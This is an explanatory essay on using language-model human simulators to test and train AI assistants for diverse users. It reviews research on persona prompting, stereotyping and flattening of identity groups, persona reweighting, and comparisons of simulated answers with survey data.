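# Simulating people of different cultures and circumstances so that AI assistants can serve them

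## What a human simulator is and what it has to predict

A human simulator is a model that predicts what a person or group of people would say, prefer, choose or be unable to do. Developers of AI assistants use simulators because recruiting real people is slow and expensive, and because some people rarely appear in research samples. Most current simulators run on a large language model, the same kind of program that powers the assistants.

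Two users might send an assistant the same request, "Book a dinner for my team of eight on Friday." One is a manager with a company card and ten minutes before the next meeting, who needs one sensible restaurant and a confirmation in the calendar. The other moved to the country four months ago, works in a warehouse, and has agreed to organise an evening at which everybody pays for themselves. The manager's restaurant would suit this user badly, because the deposit may be more than their account holds and they may not know whether the menu price includes a tip. It would be much better to suggest two cheap places that take no deposit, explain tipping in a plain sentence, and ask what the team eats. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *PersonaChatBench* with patients, some of whom need the medical words explained while others want the reasoning behind each question. They score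 finishing the task and meeting the user's needs separately, since an assistant can do well on one and badly on the other.

The manager's wish for a quiet room is a preference, which good food or a short walk could outweigh. The warehouse worker's budget is a constraint. It limits what the user can accept or do, and better food doesn't make up for exceeding it. Religious rules, disabilities and deadlines are usually constraints too, though people bend some of them. A simulator that turns everything into a satisfaction score will treat a menu at three times the budget as somewhat worse, when it should predict that the dinner won't happen.

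A simulated user is a human simulator that plays the user's side of a conversation. It normally works from a persona, a description of a person that the developer gives a language model so that it answers as that person. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) lists the forms personas have taken: the user's goal, demographic or biographical facts, an interview transcript, or a string of numbers learned from the user's past behaviour. The simplest form is demographic prompting, which supplies only traits such as age, sex, country and education.

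### Culture, circumstance and the country label

The two diners differ partly in culture, meaning the norms, values and language that a group shares. Not knowing the local rule about tips is a cultural difference. The other differences are in circumstance, which includes money, age, skill, time and health. A student who grew up near the restaurant might have the same budget as the warehouse worker, and a surgeon who arrived on the worker's flight would have the same first language but no money trouble.

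Research on culture in language technology mostly uses coarser labels. Of the papers that *CultureMINE* (2026) surveys, 72.8% use language as the main stand-in for culture, 22.2% use a country or region, and 5% use something else. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that language is popular partly because it is always present in the text, but that it hides differences between speakers. In its example, a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a sick person in Buenos Aires, or a health worker in rural Oaxaca. Geographic labels can also hide differences. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) describes a test set that groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single heading.

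A country label works as a proxy for values only if people within a country have similar values and people in different countries have different ones. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) checked both conditions in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* by pooling 558 studies that used the framework of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores groups on power distance, individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. About 80% of the variation lay within countries. The share for individuals is, if anything, higher, because each data point is the average of a sample, and averaging hides differences between people. Hofstede himself had found that country accounted for only 4.2% of the variance in answers to his survey. The pooled result covers only values of this kind, and Taras and colleagues allow that country may still be the best label available for language, customs or artefacts.

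They also suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries. This complicates the distinction above, because occupation and income are circumstances. People who have lived for years with little money may come to value different things from people who haven't, so a simulator cannot vary wealth and values independently. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) allows a culture to be any intersection of group traits and topics, even one as narrow as dog lovers from Albuquerque. In groups that small, it is hard to tell a shared norm from one person's taste. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reports that papers in the field list this confusion among their limitations.

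### How a language model comes to answer as someone else

A language model takes text and gives a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. The next word often depends on who is writing, so a model has to use clues about the author to predict well.

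Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a Berkeley dissertation, writes this as a mixture. Let $u$ be what a person says next, $c$ the text so far, and $z$ the speaker's identity, beliefs and intentions, which the text may only hint at. With the possible speakers counted one by one, the mixture is

$$P(u \mid c) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid c)\, P(u \mid z, c).$$

The formula takes everyone who could be speaking, works out what each would say, and weights each by how likely they are to be the speaker, given the text. A persona changes $c$. Adding "I send half my wages home" before the question about dinner shifts the weight towards people who would ask about the deposit. Kang claims only that pretraining leaves a model behaving roughly as if it did this calculation, not that the model carries it out internally.

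Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as transcripts of conversations. Post-training is later training that turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers typically fine-tune the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model has usually learned to score answers from people's choices between them.

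All this makes a model a better assistant but harder to use as a simulator. A post-trained model is less likely to give the curt, confused and off-topic replies that real users give. Yet according to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), the dominant practice is to tell a post-trained model to play a persona. Kang objects that this produces an assistant's idea of how such a user ought to behave. Across seven model families and five collections of conversations, Kang found that base models (pretrained models with no post-training) came closer to human users in wording, conversational moves and variety.

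*SimBench* (2025), which tests 45 models on 20 datasets of group-level human behaviour, offers some independent support for this. It also reports a trade-off between standard post-training and the ability to simulate diverse opinions, although larger models did better overall. But Kang's own Tandem method still uses a post-trained model to choose among the base model's candidate replies, so the case for dividing the work between the two models is stronger than the case for giving up post-trained models.

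### Three uses, and what each needs

Developers use human simulators to test an assistant, train it, and predict what a user wants during a conversation. A simulator can be good enough for one of these jobs and useless for another.

In testing, a simulated user talks to the assistant and the developer examines how the conversation went. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, define the goal ambitiously, as an agent that reproduces every action a particular user might take on a particular task with a particular system. The simulator has to predict behaviour over several turns, including what the user volunteers, what they mention only in the fourth message, and when they give up. The usual set-up rules out some of this behaviour. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user typically cannot decline the goal, so the test takes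 the user's willingness for granted. It therefore misses somebody on a small budget who looks at the prices and closes the window.

Balog and Zhai argue that a simulator need not be perfect to be useful. They compare simulators to the standard test collections for search engines, which have incomplete judgements of which pages are relevant but still tend to rank the engines in much the same order as complete judgements would. This works as long as the errors affect all the systems equally. Simulated users often don't meet this condition. For example, a simulated user with endless patience gives an advantage to an assistant that asks fifteen questions before booking anything.

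Training an assistant requires large numbers of simulated users in the right proportions. A simulator can supply practice conversations or score the assistant's responses. Balog and Zhai count the reward model as a user simulator because it predicts what people would prefer. On that view, any assistant that learned from a reward model has already learned from a simulated human, so it matters which humans the reward model learned from. They also hold that, for synthetic training data, matching the overall distribution of real behaviour often matters more than making any one simulated person realistic. Simulator errors do more harm in training than in testing because the assistant adapts to whatever the simulator rewards.

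Prediction during a conversation is about one person. If 30% of a group avoid pork, a simulator can reproduce that figure exactly and still not predict whether a particular guest does. *RADIUS* (2026) separates simulators of individuals from simulators of populations, and the two need different measures. Suppose that 60 people in 100 prefer restaurant A and 40 prefer B. A simulator that answers A for everybody is right about 60 individuals but badly wrong about the group. One that answers at random, choosing A 60% of the time, matches the group but is right about only 52 individuals on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Which is better depends on the use. The most ambitious attempt to get individuals right is the digital twin, a simulator of one real person built from that person's own interview or survey answers.

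### From hand-written rules to language models

Predicting what one live user will do is the oldest of these ideas. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes decades of work on user models, mostly hand-written rules and logic, meant to let a system adapt to the person using it. Around the turn of the century, researchers on spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone lines for booking flights, began to want a synthetic user that represented a whole population, because there were far too few real conversations for a system to practise on. One group was working with about 10<sup>87</sup> possible dialogue states, while the available collections held around a thousand annotated dialogues.

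In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical simulator for this purpose. It chose the user's next action from the system's last action alone, $P(a_u \mid a_s)$, so the simulated user could contradict earlier answers. Schatzmann and colleagues give an example in which the simulated caller is flying from New York and, one question later, is going to New York. Later designs corrected this by giving the simulated user a fixed goal.

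The best known of them is the agenda-based simulator of Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*. The simulated user's goal has two parts: constraints (a bar, in the centre, serving beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The program turns these into a stack of things the user still has to say, in order of priority, with a goodbye at the bottom. On each turn it takes one or more items off the top. If the dialogue system offers a place that breaks a constraint, the program puts a reaction on top of the stack. Schatzmann and Young trained a dialogue system against this simulator and tested it with 36 real people. It did better than a hand-crafted version on task completion and user satisfaction.

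The program gave each of these simulated users a goal drawn at random from the system's own database. The users differed in their "constraints", which were search terms such as Chinese food or a bar, but not in income, religion or command of the language. Even for this narrow task, *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) names the gap between simulators and humans as the main limitation of training systems this way.

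Language models removed the need to list in advance what a user could say. In *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023), examples in the prompt were enough to produce varied and fairly complex user turns, though the simulator worked best with single-intent goals, and somebody still had to write the goals. The older agenda-driven approach is still in use, for example in *ARGUS* (2026). Language models also made it possible to give a simulated user a biography. Establishing whether the biography changes behaviour as a real one would is much harder than establishing whether the caller remembers a detail such as New York.

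### The hope and the fear

In *Towards a science of human simulation*, a keynote at a workshop on persona modelling in Mexico City in December 2025, the computer scientist Tim Althoff said that simulating individuals could empower underrepresented people, allow safety assessments tailored to each person, and improve accessibility. He warned that it could also lead to automated exclusion and misrepresentation. Current models, he said, often treat people as if they were all alike and optimise for a fictitious "average user".

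Much of the hope for simulation comes from its low price. Kang puts the cost of recruiting people through commercial platforms at $18 to $61 per participant-hour, compared with roughly $0.02 per hour for a simulated persona. (That is a factor of about 900 to 3,000; the dissertation gives 90 to 300, which does not follow from its own figures.) Kang also expects simulation to reach people whom researchers rarely can, including the ill and the incarcerated. Balog and Zhai add that when records of real use come mainly from younger, technically confident people, a developer can balance the data by simulating the missing users.

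A developer can easily balance the numbers in a simulated population, for example by asking for a thousand recent immigrants on small budgets. But if such people wrote little of the text the model learned from, the simulations may reflect how other people imagine them. The usual remedy is to compare the simulated answers with real ones, though real answers are scarcest for people whom nobody recruits for studies. Althoff proposes systematic evaluation that starts from specific individuals, goals and applications, with a large new benchmark as a first step. For the warehouse worker's dinner, that would mean finding some people in that position and asking them.

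## Why models stereotype the groups they simulate

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that the way language models learn leads them to simulate a group as other people imagine it. They test this argument on groups in the United States. They expect the problem to persist in new models because they trace it to the usual training method. They make no claim about models trained differently, such as on text that records who wrote it.

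### The argument from training

Text on the web seldom records the author's race, sex or eyesight. A blind woman who posts about mortgage rates usually doesn't mention her blindness. The words "a blind person" appear mostly in text about blind people, and sighted people may have written at least half of that text. A prompt to speak as a blind person therefore steers the model towards that text. Wang and colleagues call the result misportrayal, meaning that a simulated group member says what outsiders think of the group rather than what its members say. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 answered that it viewed the issue differently, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". In terms of Kang's mixture of speakers, the persona was supposed to shift weight towards blind speakers but instead shifts it towards people who use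 the word "blind".

Wang and colleagues argue that the training objective leads to flattening, where simulated members of a group differ from one another less than real members do. The cross-entropy loss used to train language models penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The researchers reason that this rewards the likelier answer, so less common views drop out.

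This step is weaker than it looks. Suppose 60% of a group would answer A and 40% would answer B, and the model gives A a probability of $q$. Its expected loss is

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. A model that had learned perfectly would therefore answer B 40% of the time, and a model that forgot the minority would pay for it. So something else must do at least part of the flattening, and post-training is the obvious suspect, since people tend to reward agreeable, widely acceptable answers. Kang's finding that base models are more varied points the same way. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect this kind of training in the GPT models. But one of their other models had learned from data without the moralising answers, and it was flat too. It was still a model trained to follow instructions, so it doesn't settle the matter.

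Models' answers can also lack variety when nobody mentions identity. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players each name a number from 11 to 20. Each player receives that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Human choices ranged widely, with a median of 17, while the models nearly always chose 19 or 20.

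Essentialising, the last part of the argument, has more to do with the prompt than with training. To essentialise an identity is to treat it as a fixed trait that explains what a person thinks. A developer who tells a model only that it is a Black woman living in America has already assumed that this is what makes her answers different, and has given the model no other information about her. GPT-4 opened replies with "Hey girl!" when simulating a Black woman and "Hey, friend!" when simulating a White man. Country is a weak clue to a person's values, and a prompt that names a country and little else encourages the model to rely heavily on it.

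### Insiders, outsiders and four models

To test the argument, Wang and colleagues ran studies with 3,200 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. The studies covered 16 identities: three races, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations, and three categories of disability (ADHD, impaired vision and none). Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B then played the same identities. The researchers ran the models in July and August 2023, so all four are now old.

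Nearly all of the nine questions were open-ended. One asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Two asked for political opinions on topics where the groups were likely to differ. Three asked participants to judge or rephrase a text, for example to explain whether a message was offensive. The remaining three were included only to test how varied the models' answers were.

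Wang and colleagues mainly tested whether a model's answers were closer to the insiders' or the outsiders'. They used six measures of closeness, based on shared words, ratings on a five-point scale, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per question. On life in America, simulated White people were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons, people with impaired vision in 18, and non-binary people in 16. On the two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons, non-binary people were closer to the imitations in 32, the most of any group. People with impaired vision and members of Generation Z followed with 27 each, then women with 26 and White people with 15. The effect disappeared on tasks that involved judging a text, where identity made little difference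 to anybody's answers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that White people are on this list because White Americans rarely remark on their own race, so explicit mentions of whiteness come disproportionately from others. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The explanation fits the pattern, but nobody counted who wrote what in the training text.

I would not read the counts as a measure of how large the error is. In many cases the insiders' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, and in those cases it matters little which group a model resembles. Some of the models' resemblance to the outsiders may also come from playing a role, since both were answering as somebody else while the insiders answered as themselves.

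The finding that simulated answers vary less than human ones is harder to dispute. It held on nearly every measure, for every model and almost every identity. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. Simulated non-binary people often made much the same complaint, that others ignored their pronouns. A real participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

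Replacing the label "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to what Black participants said, though not in every model. Names helped less with White personas. They also can't help with the groups that models simulated worst on both kinds of question, because a name doesn't indicate that somebody is blind or non-binary. Another remedy was to raise the temperature, which makes the model pick less probable words more often. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced gibberish, and even then its answers were as varied as people's only on the measure that counts unusual words, which gibberish inflates.

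A developer who only wants varied answers, perhaps to find odd cases before a launch, doesn't need to name demographic groups. Short biographies written by crowdworkers usually produced the widest range of answers. Star signs also did well on Wizard Vicuna, so a prompt can make answers more varied without adding anything true about people.

### How a group can be too uniform and too distinctive

Over-determination means that group membership predicts simulated answers more strongly than it predicts real people's answers. It can occur together with flattening, as a constructed example shows, although *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls it the "measurable opposite" of the worry that models flatten minorities.

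Two groups of equal size say how much they like splitting a restaurant bill equally, by moving a slider from 1 to 5. The real groups average 2.9 and 3.1, and within each group the standard deviation is 1.0. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, divides exactly into a part between the groups and a part within them. The share that group membership explains, which statisticians call eta-squared, is

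$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{between-group variance}}{\text{between-group variance} + \text{within-group variance}}.$$

The overall mean is 3.0, so each group's mean lies 0.1 away from it and the between-group variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The within-group variance is 1.0² = 1.00. Group therefore explains 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the total variance, so knowing someone's group barely helps you predict how they feel about the bill.

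Now suppose a model's simulated groups average 2.6 and 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4 within each group. The between-group and within-group variances are both 0.4² = 0.16, so group membership explains half of the total variance. The middle rows of the table show one change at a time.

| | Group means | Standard deviation within each group | Between-group variance | Within-group variance | Share explained by group |
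|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.9 and 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Less spread within groups | 2.9 and 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 6% |
| Means further apart | 2.6 and 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 14% |
| Both | 2.6 and 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 50% |

Flattening alone raises the share of variance that group explains about sixfold, even though the gap between the groups' averages hasn't grown. In the extreme case, a model that gave every member their group's true average would get both averages right, but group would explain 100% of the variance.

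The apparent contradiction arises mostly because the two papers use "flatten" differently. Chen and colleagues use it for washing out differences between groups, whereas Wang and colleagues use it for differences within one. In a supplement, Wang and colleagues also report that the models exaggerated differences between identities more than the outsiders' imitations did. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) matched simulated respondents to 14,000 real Europeans and found too little variance together with over-determination in both models tested. Suchecki and Florès describe the model as behaving more like a judge who applies a few cues from a description with unusual consistency than like one of the many people who fit that description.

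The spread ratio, the standard deviation of simulated answers divided by that of real ones, can therefore mislead when a developer computes it for the whole population. If the simulated group means were 2.1 and 3.9 and the standard deviation within groups were 0.45, the total variance would be 1.01, the same as for the real answers. The spread ratio would be 1 and the overall average would be correct, but group would explain 80% of the variance in the simulated answers, compared with 1% in the real ones.

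An assistant that learned from such a population would treat a user's background as decisive when it barely matters. It would also get no practice with people who differ from most of their group, such as a recent immigrant who wants the expensive restaurant.

### Stereotypes in generated text

Simulated users mostly produce sentences, which are harder to analyse than slider answers. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, made an early attempt to measure stereotyping in such text. They define a caricature as text that is recognisably the persona's and that exaggerates the persona's typical features at the expense of the topic. They had GPT-4 write forum posts on a topic as an unspecified "person", posts as the persona with no topic given, and posts as the persona on the topic. They first tested whether a classifier could tell the persona's posts on the topic from the unspecified person's.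 They then scored the persona's posts on the topic from 0 to 1, where a post scored 0 reads like anybody discussing the topic and a post scored 1 reads like the persona with no topic at all.

In one case, when the topic was computers and electronics, the unspecified person wrote about that topic, but the non-binary person wrote about identity. Across the forum posts, the most caricatured personas were non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, presumably because the persona was then the only specific detail in the prompt. However, the caricature score only compares GPT-4's posts with each other, and it missed some stereotypes. Simulated women scored low, even though one who was given no topic raved about a new vacuum cleaner.

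Two years later, in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that five newer open models stereotyped similar groups. They asked the models to write self-descriptions and social media profiles as people from 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. They then counted marked words, which occur significantly more often for a group than for a reference group (here White or male). The texts for non-binary personas had the most marked words and varied least in meaning. Those for Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also had many marked words and little variety. Typical words included "strength" and "resilience" for Black women, "hospitality" and "faith" for Middle Eastern men, and "beer" and "computer" for White men.

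Some models even switched languages. The prompts were all in English, but when Lutz and colleagues used explicit labels in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in another language. It wrote none in another language when they presented the same labels as an interviewer's questions and the persona's answers. The interview format and the use of surnames generally reduced marked words in all five models. However, a surname common among Black Americans sometimes produced a Parisian persona. Such errors are a serious drawback for anyone simulating people outside the United States.

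Lutz and colleagues did not compare the simulated self-descriptions with ones that real people had written. They start from the principle that race and gender alone should not make self-descriptions differ. This is a reasonable guard against tokenism, but it doesn't establish how often a Spanish speaker in the United States would put some Spanish in a profile. The marked words therefore show that the models have a formula for each group, but not how much that formula differs from what real people write.

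For the opinion questions, human answers were available for comparison, and Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, was among the worst at matching their distribution. It was good at finding the majority opinion in each group, but in 88% of cases it put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option. It seems to have learned what most members of a group think and then assigned that view to nearly all of them. The much smaller OLMo-2-7B came closest to the human distributions.

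Nearly all these studies concern American identities, but *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) examined personas for religion, gender and political affiliation in Bangladesh. People rated the models' responses below human ones in every category.

### Can developers fix it?

Every simulation has to generalise, because nobody can describe each user completely. In *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) respond to the argument that this makes flattening necessary. They accept abstraction but object to models that ignore how age, race, class and experience of institutions combine to shape beliefs. A generalisation can also show how much members of a group differ by adding just one number, such as a standard deviation of 1.0 alongside a mean of 3.1.

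A better defence is that the simulator would replace guesses by other outsiders, such as a product team that has never met a blind customer. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared how well people and a language model predicted the judgments of men and women. People made more errors about the other sex, especially women predicting men, while the model's error stayed fairly stable. If a team can't reach insiders, the model may well be more accurate than the team's own guesses. But these were judging tasks, the kind on which Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal. The result may not carry over to a question about what it is like to be blind.

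Anthis and colleagues make the fullest case for optimism. They agree that simulations often show high diversity across groups but low diversity within them, and they think this problem is tractable. They also point out that removing every stereotype would make simulations worse. A simulation should reproduce the patterns that exist in the real population, whether or not they look like stereotypes. About 90% of Fortune 500 executives were men in 2024, so a simulation that made half of them women would be wrong. It would also be wrong to make most American pharmacists men, because 60% of them are now women.

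They too advise against bare demographic labels. A label can steer a model towards text such as a blog post about race, and post-training may teach it to assume that anyone who mentions a group is a typical member. They prefer to give the model richer context, such as an interview with a real person, or to ask it to predict a group's answers as an outside expert instead of playing a member. Further training on human survey data is another option. They report poor results so far from asking a model for a whole distribution of answers at once, which could address flattening more directly.

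Most of this is a research programme, and I find it more convincing for flattening than for misportrayal. A developer can widen the spread of answers with better prompts or different training. But to correct how a model portrays blind people, someone has to collect text that blind people wrote and label it as theirs, or interview them, an expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

### Changing the set of personas

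Some developers correct the population a model simulates rather than the model itself. The simplest correction is to give each persona a weight so that the totals match official statistics. The usual method, raking, adjusts the weights to match the totals for sex, then for age, then for region, and repeats until all of them fit. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, tried raking on a million Korean personas from Nvidia. Before raking, no subgroup defined by sex, age and province was more than 1.81 percentage points off its share in the April 2026 population register, and raking improved the match.

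Song and Hong note that weights of this kind can't adjust for differences within a cell, meaning the people who share a sex, age group and province. In the restaurant bill example, each simulated group already made up half the population, as in reality, so weighting would have changed nothing.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, go further and choose personas by the answers they lead to. They had a language model write some 160,000 short portraits from people's posts on Reddit, Twitter and blogs. A model then filled in a personality questionnaire as each portrait, and Hu and colleagues compared the results with those of a million real people. If $x_i$ stands for the answers given as persona $i$, its weight is

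$$w_i = \frac{\hat r_{\text{human}}(x_i)}{\hat r_{\text{persona}}(x_i)},$$

the estimated frequency of such answers among humans divided by their frequency among the personas. Answers twice as common among humans get a weight of 2. Hu and colleagues kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights, and from those sampled more often the ones whose answers lay closer to the human answers overall.

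Six existing persona sets were all far from the human personality distribution, though closer than a model with no persona. Hu and colleagues' new set cut the distance by about 32% compared with the best earlier set, according to *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from a company that sells simulations. Hu and colleagues also report less bias across seven evaluation datasets, so the gain isn't confined to the questionnaire they tuned on. Dahiya objects that the method doesn't reduce misportrayal or flattening. The objection is a little too strong on flattening, because matching the human distribution should restore some of the overall spread.

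The objection about misportrayal is sound because the weights depend on the model's output in each role. If the model makes everybody too agreeable, the method will give more weight to portraits of unusually disagreeable people until the overall distribution is correct, even though the individuals are still misportrayed. Weighting also can't add people who have no portrait. Hu and colleagues started from authors with at least six posts, removed text that wasn't in English, and kept only posts that a model rated high-quality and harmless. This excludes, for example, a warehouse worker who arrived four months ago and has never posted anything in English.

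## Comparing simulated groups with national and cross-cultural surveys

Large surveys record people's answers together with their age, sex, education and country, so a researcher can use them to check a simulator without recruiting anybody. The researcher puts a real respondent's traits into a prompt, has the model answer a survey question as that person, and compares its answer with the real one. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often the model is right about individuals and whether its answers are distributed across the options in the same proportions as the real ones.

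Most researchers who compare countries use the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, family, politics and trust since the 1980s. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) describes the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists draw from the survey. The map reduces ten indicators, including happiness, trust in other people, national pride and the importance of God, to two scores. One score runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores, so the map leaves out variation within countries. Taras and colleagues found that, for similar values, this variation is much larger than the variation between countries.

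Chen and colleagues trace the current enthusiasm for "silicon samples" of simulated respondents to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023), which found that models prompted with people's demographic traits could reproduce aggregate patterns in American political surveys. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) showed that such answers could misrepresent how much opinion varies, both in the whole population and within subgroups. Both findings can be true of the same model, because a simulated population can match the real average while attributing opinions to the wrong people.

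### Can a simulator beat a table?

A simulator's accuracy means little by itself. If 80% of people give the same answer to a question, a program that always gives that answer is right 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore compared four models with a demographic lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with the same traits. For a Kenyan, the table uses the answers of Kenyans in the same age group with the same level of education. If there are fewer than 20 of them, it uses all Kenyans, and if there are still too few, it uses everyone who answered the question. Chen and colleagues built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half.

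This comparison used questions from two surveys. Ten came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and covered matters such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks. Another 16 came from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time. The best model tied with it, and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was about nine points behind. A logistic regression on the same traits did better than the table and all the models, at 62.2%. On the cross-cultural questions, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%.

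The size of that gap owes something to the scoring. Many of the World Values Survey questions have a ten-point scale, on which a prediction of 7 counts as wrong if the person said 8. In terms of distance, the best model missed by 1.83 points on average and the table by 1.74, so they were much closer than the accuracy figures suggest. (The table was still ahead, even though it picks the commonest answer, which isn't the best strategy for keeping distances small.)

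The table also had the advantage of containing thousands of real answers to the question on the test. People really need a simulator for questions that nobody has asked, such as whether recent immigrants would rather have an assistant explain tipping or just add the tip, and no such table exists for those. The comparison doesn't show how well models do on them. But where a survey has already covered the question, its table is free and better than the simulated answers a developer would pay for.

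The models were much better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers, provided the prompt asked for one. Chen and colleagues used one prompt that asked for a single answer and another that asked for the probability of every option. They measured the gap between simulated and real distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. On the American questions, the divergence was 0.056 to 0.090 when the prompt asked for a single answer and 0.011 to 0.023 when it asked for probabilities. Small models had difficulty producing probabilities in the required format, and Llama-3.1-8B failed to return a usable distribution for 85% of the World Values Survey prompts.

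### Reading group differences off a simulation

The simulated respondents' opinions follow their politics much more closely than real people's do, but a developer who saw only those low divergences would probably trust the simulation. In the General Social Survey, people's political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. In the models' answers, they explained up to 67%. For attitudes to the roles of men and women, where politics does matter, the figures were about 10% for real people and 60% to 69% for the models. Sampling noise can't account for these gaps, because with about 100 simulated respondents in seven political categories, chance alone would make politics appear to explain only some 6% of the variation.

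Part of the over-determination may come from asking for one answer. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals trust the banks. A model that gives its best guess for each person will have every conservative trusting them and every liberal distrusting them, so politics will explain all the variation in its answers. The single-answer prompt asked for this kind of guess. But over-determination also appeared with the distribution prompt, and on the American questions it was about as strong as with the single-answer prompt for both Claude models, so guessing the majority answer isn't the whole explanation.

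Chen and colleagues then worked out what a product team would decide if it relied on the simulation. Such a team might want to know which segment of users cares most about something and how far apart the segments are. For each question and trait, the researchers calculated the share of each segment that answered at the high end of the scale and compared the simulated shares with the real ones.

- With single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the highest and lowest segments was 2.3 times the real gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey.
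- The simulation picked the wrong top segment in 50% of American cases and 72% of cross-cultural ones.
- In 28% of the cross-cultural cases the real segments differed by at most 10 percentage points and the simulated ones by at least 25. For two of the other models this figure reached 41%.

In one of these cases, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, while the simulated people differed by 74. A team that believed the simulated gap was real might build two versions of a product for people who want the same thing.

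The count of wrong segments is a harsh measure because picking the wrong segment counts as a full mistake even when the real segments are nearly tied. The cross-cultural figures may also be too high because of small samples. Each question had about 90 simulated respondents spread over 63 countries, so many countries had only one or two, and groups that small differ a lot by chance. Neither point applies to the 74-point gap, which was between a few levels of education.

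The order of the options also affected the answers, though it shouldn't have. Reversing it changed about 10% of the Claude models' answers to the American questions and 14% to 23% of their answers to the World Values Survey. Running the same American prompt again changed 1% to 3% of answers.

### Pollsters and a benchmark

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, published an experiment comparing its own polls with synthetic surveys, in which digital twins with profiles of background information answered in place of people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that they exaggerated differences between demographic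 groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The sample therefore showed both over-determination and flattening, as in the constructed example of the restaurant bill, even though digital twins normally carry more information than a bare list of traits.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports errors for another system, THESEUS. Verasight, a survey company, has an interest in the answer. THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on voting intentions for Congress, both of which pollsters ask about constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because a larger sample reduces random sampling error but not the model's mistakes, which all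 the simulated respondents share.

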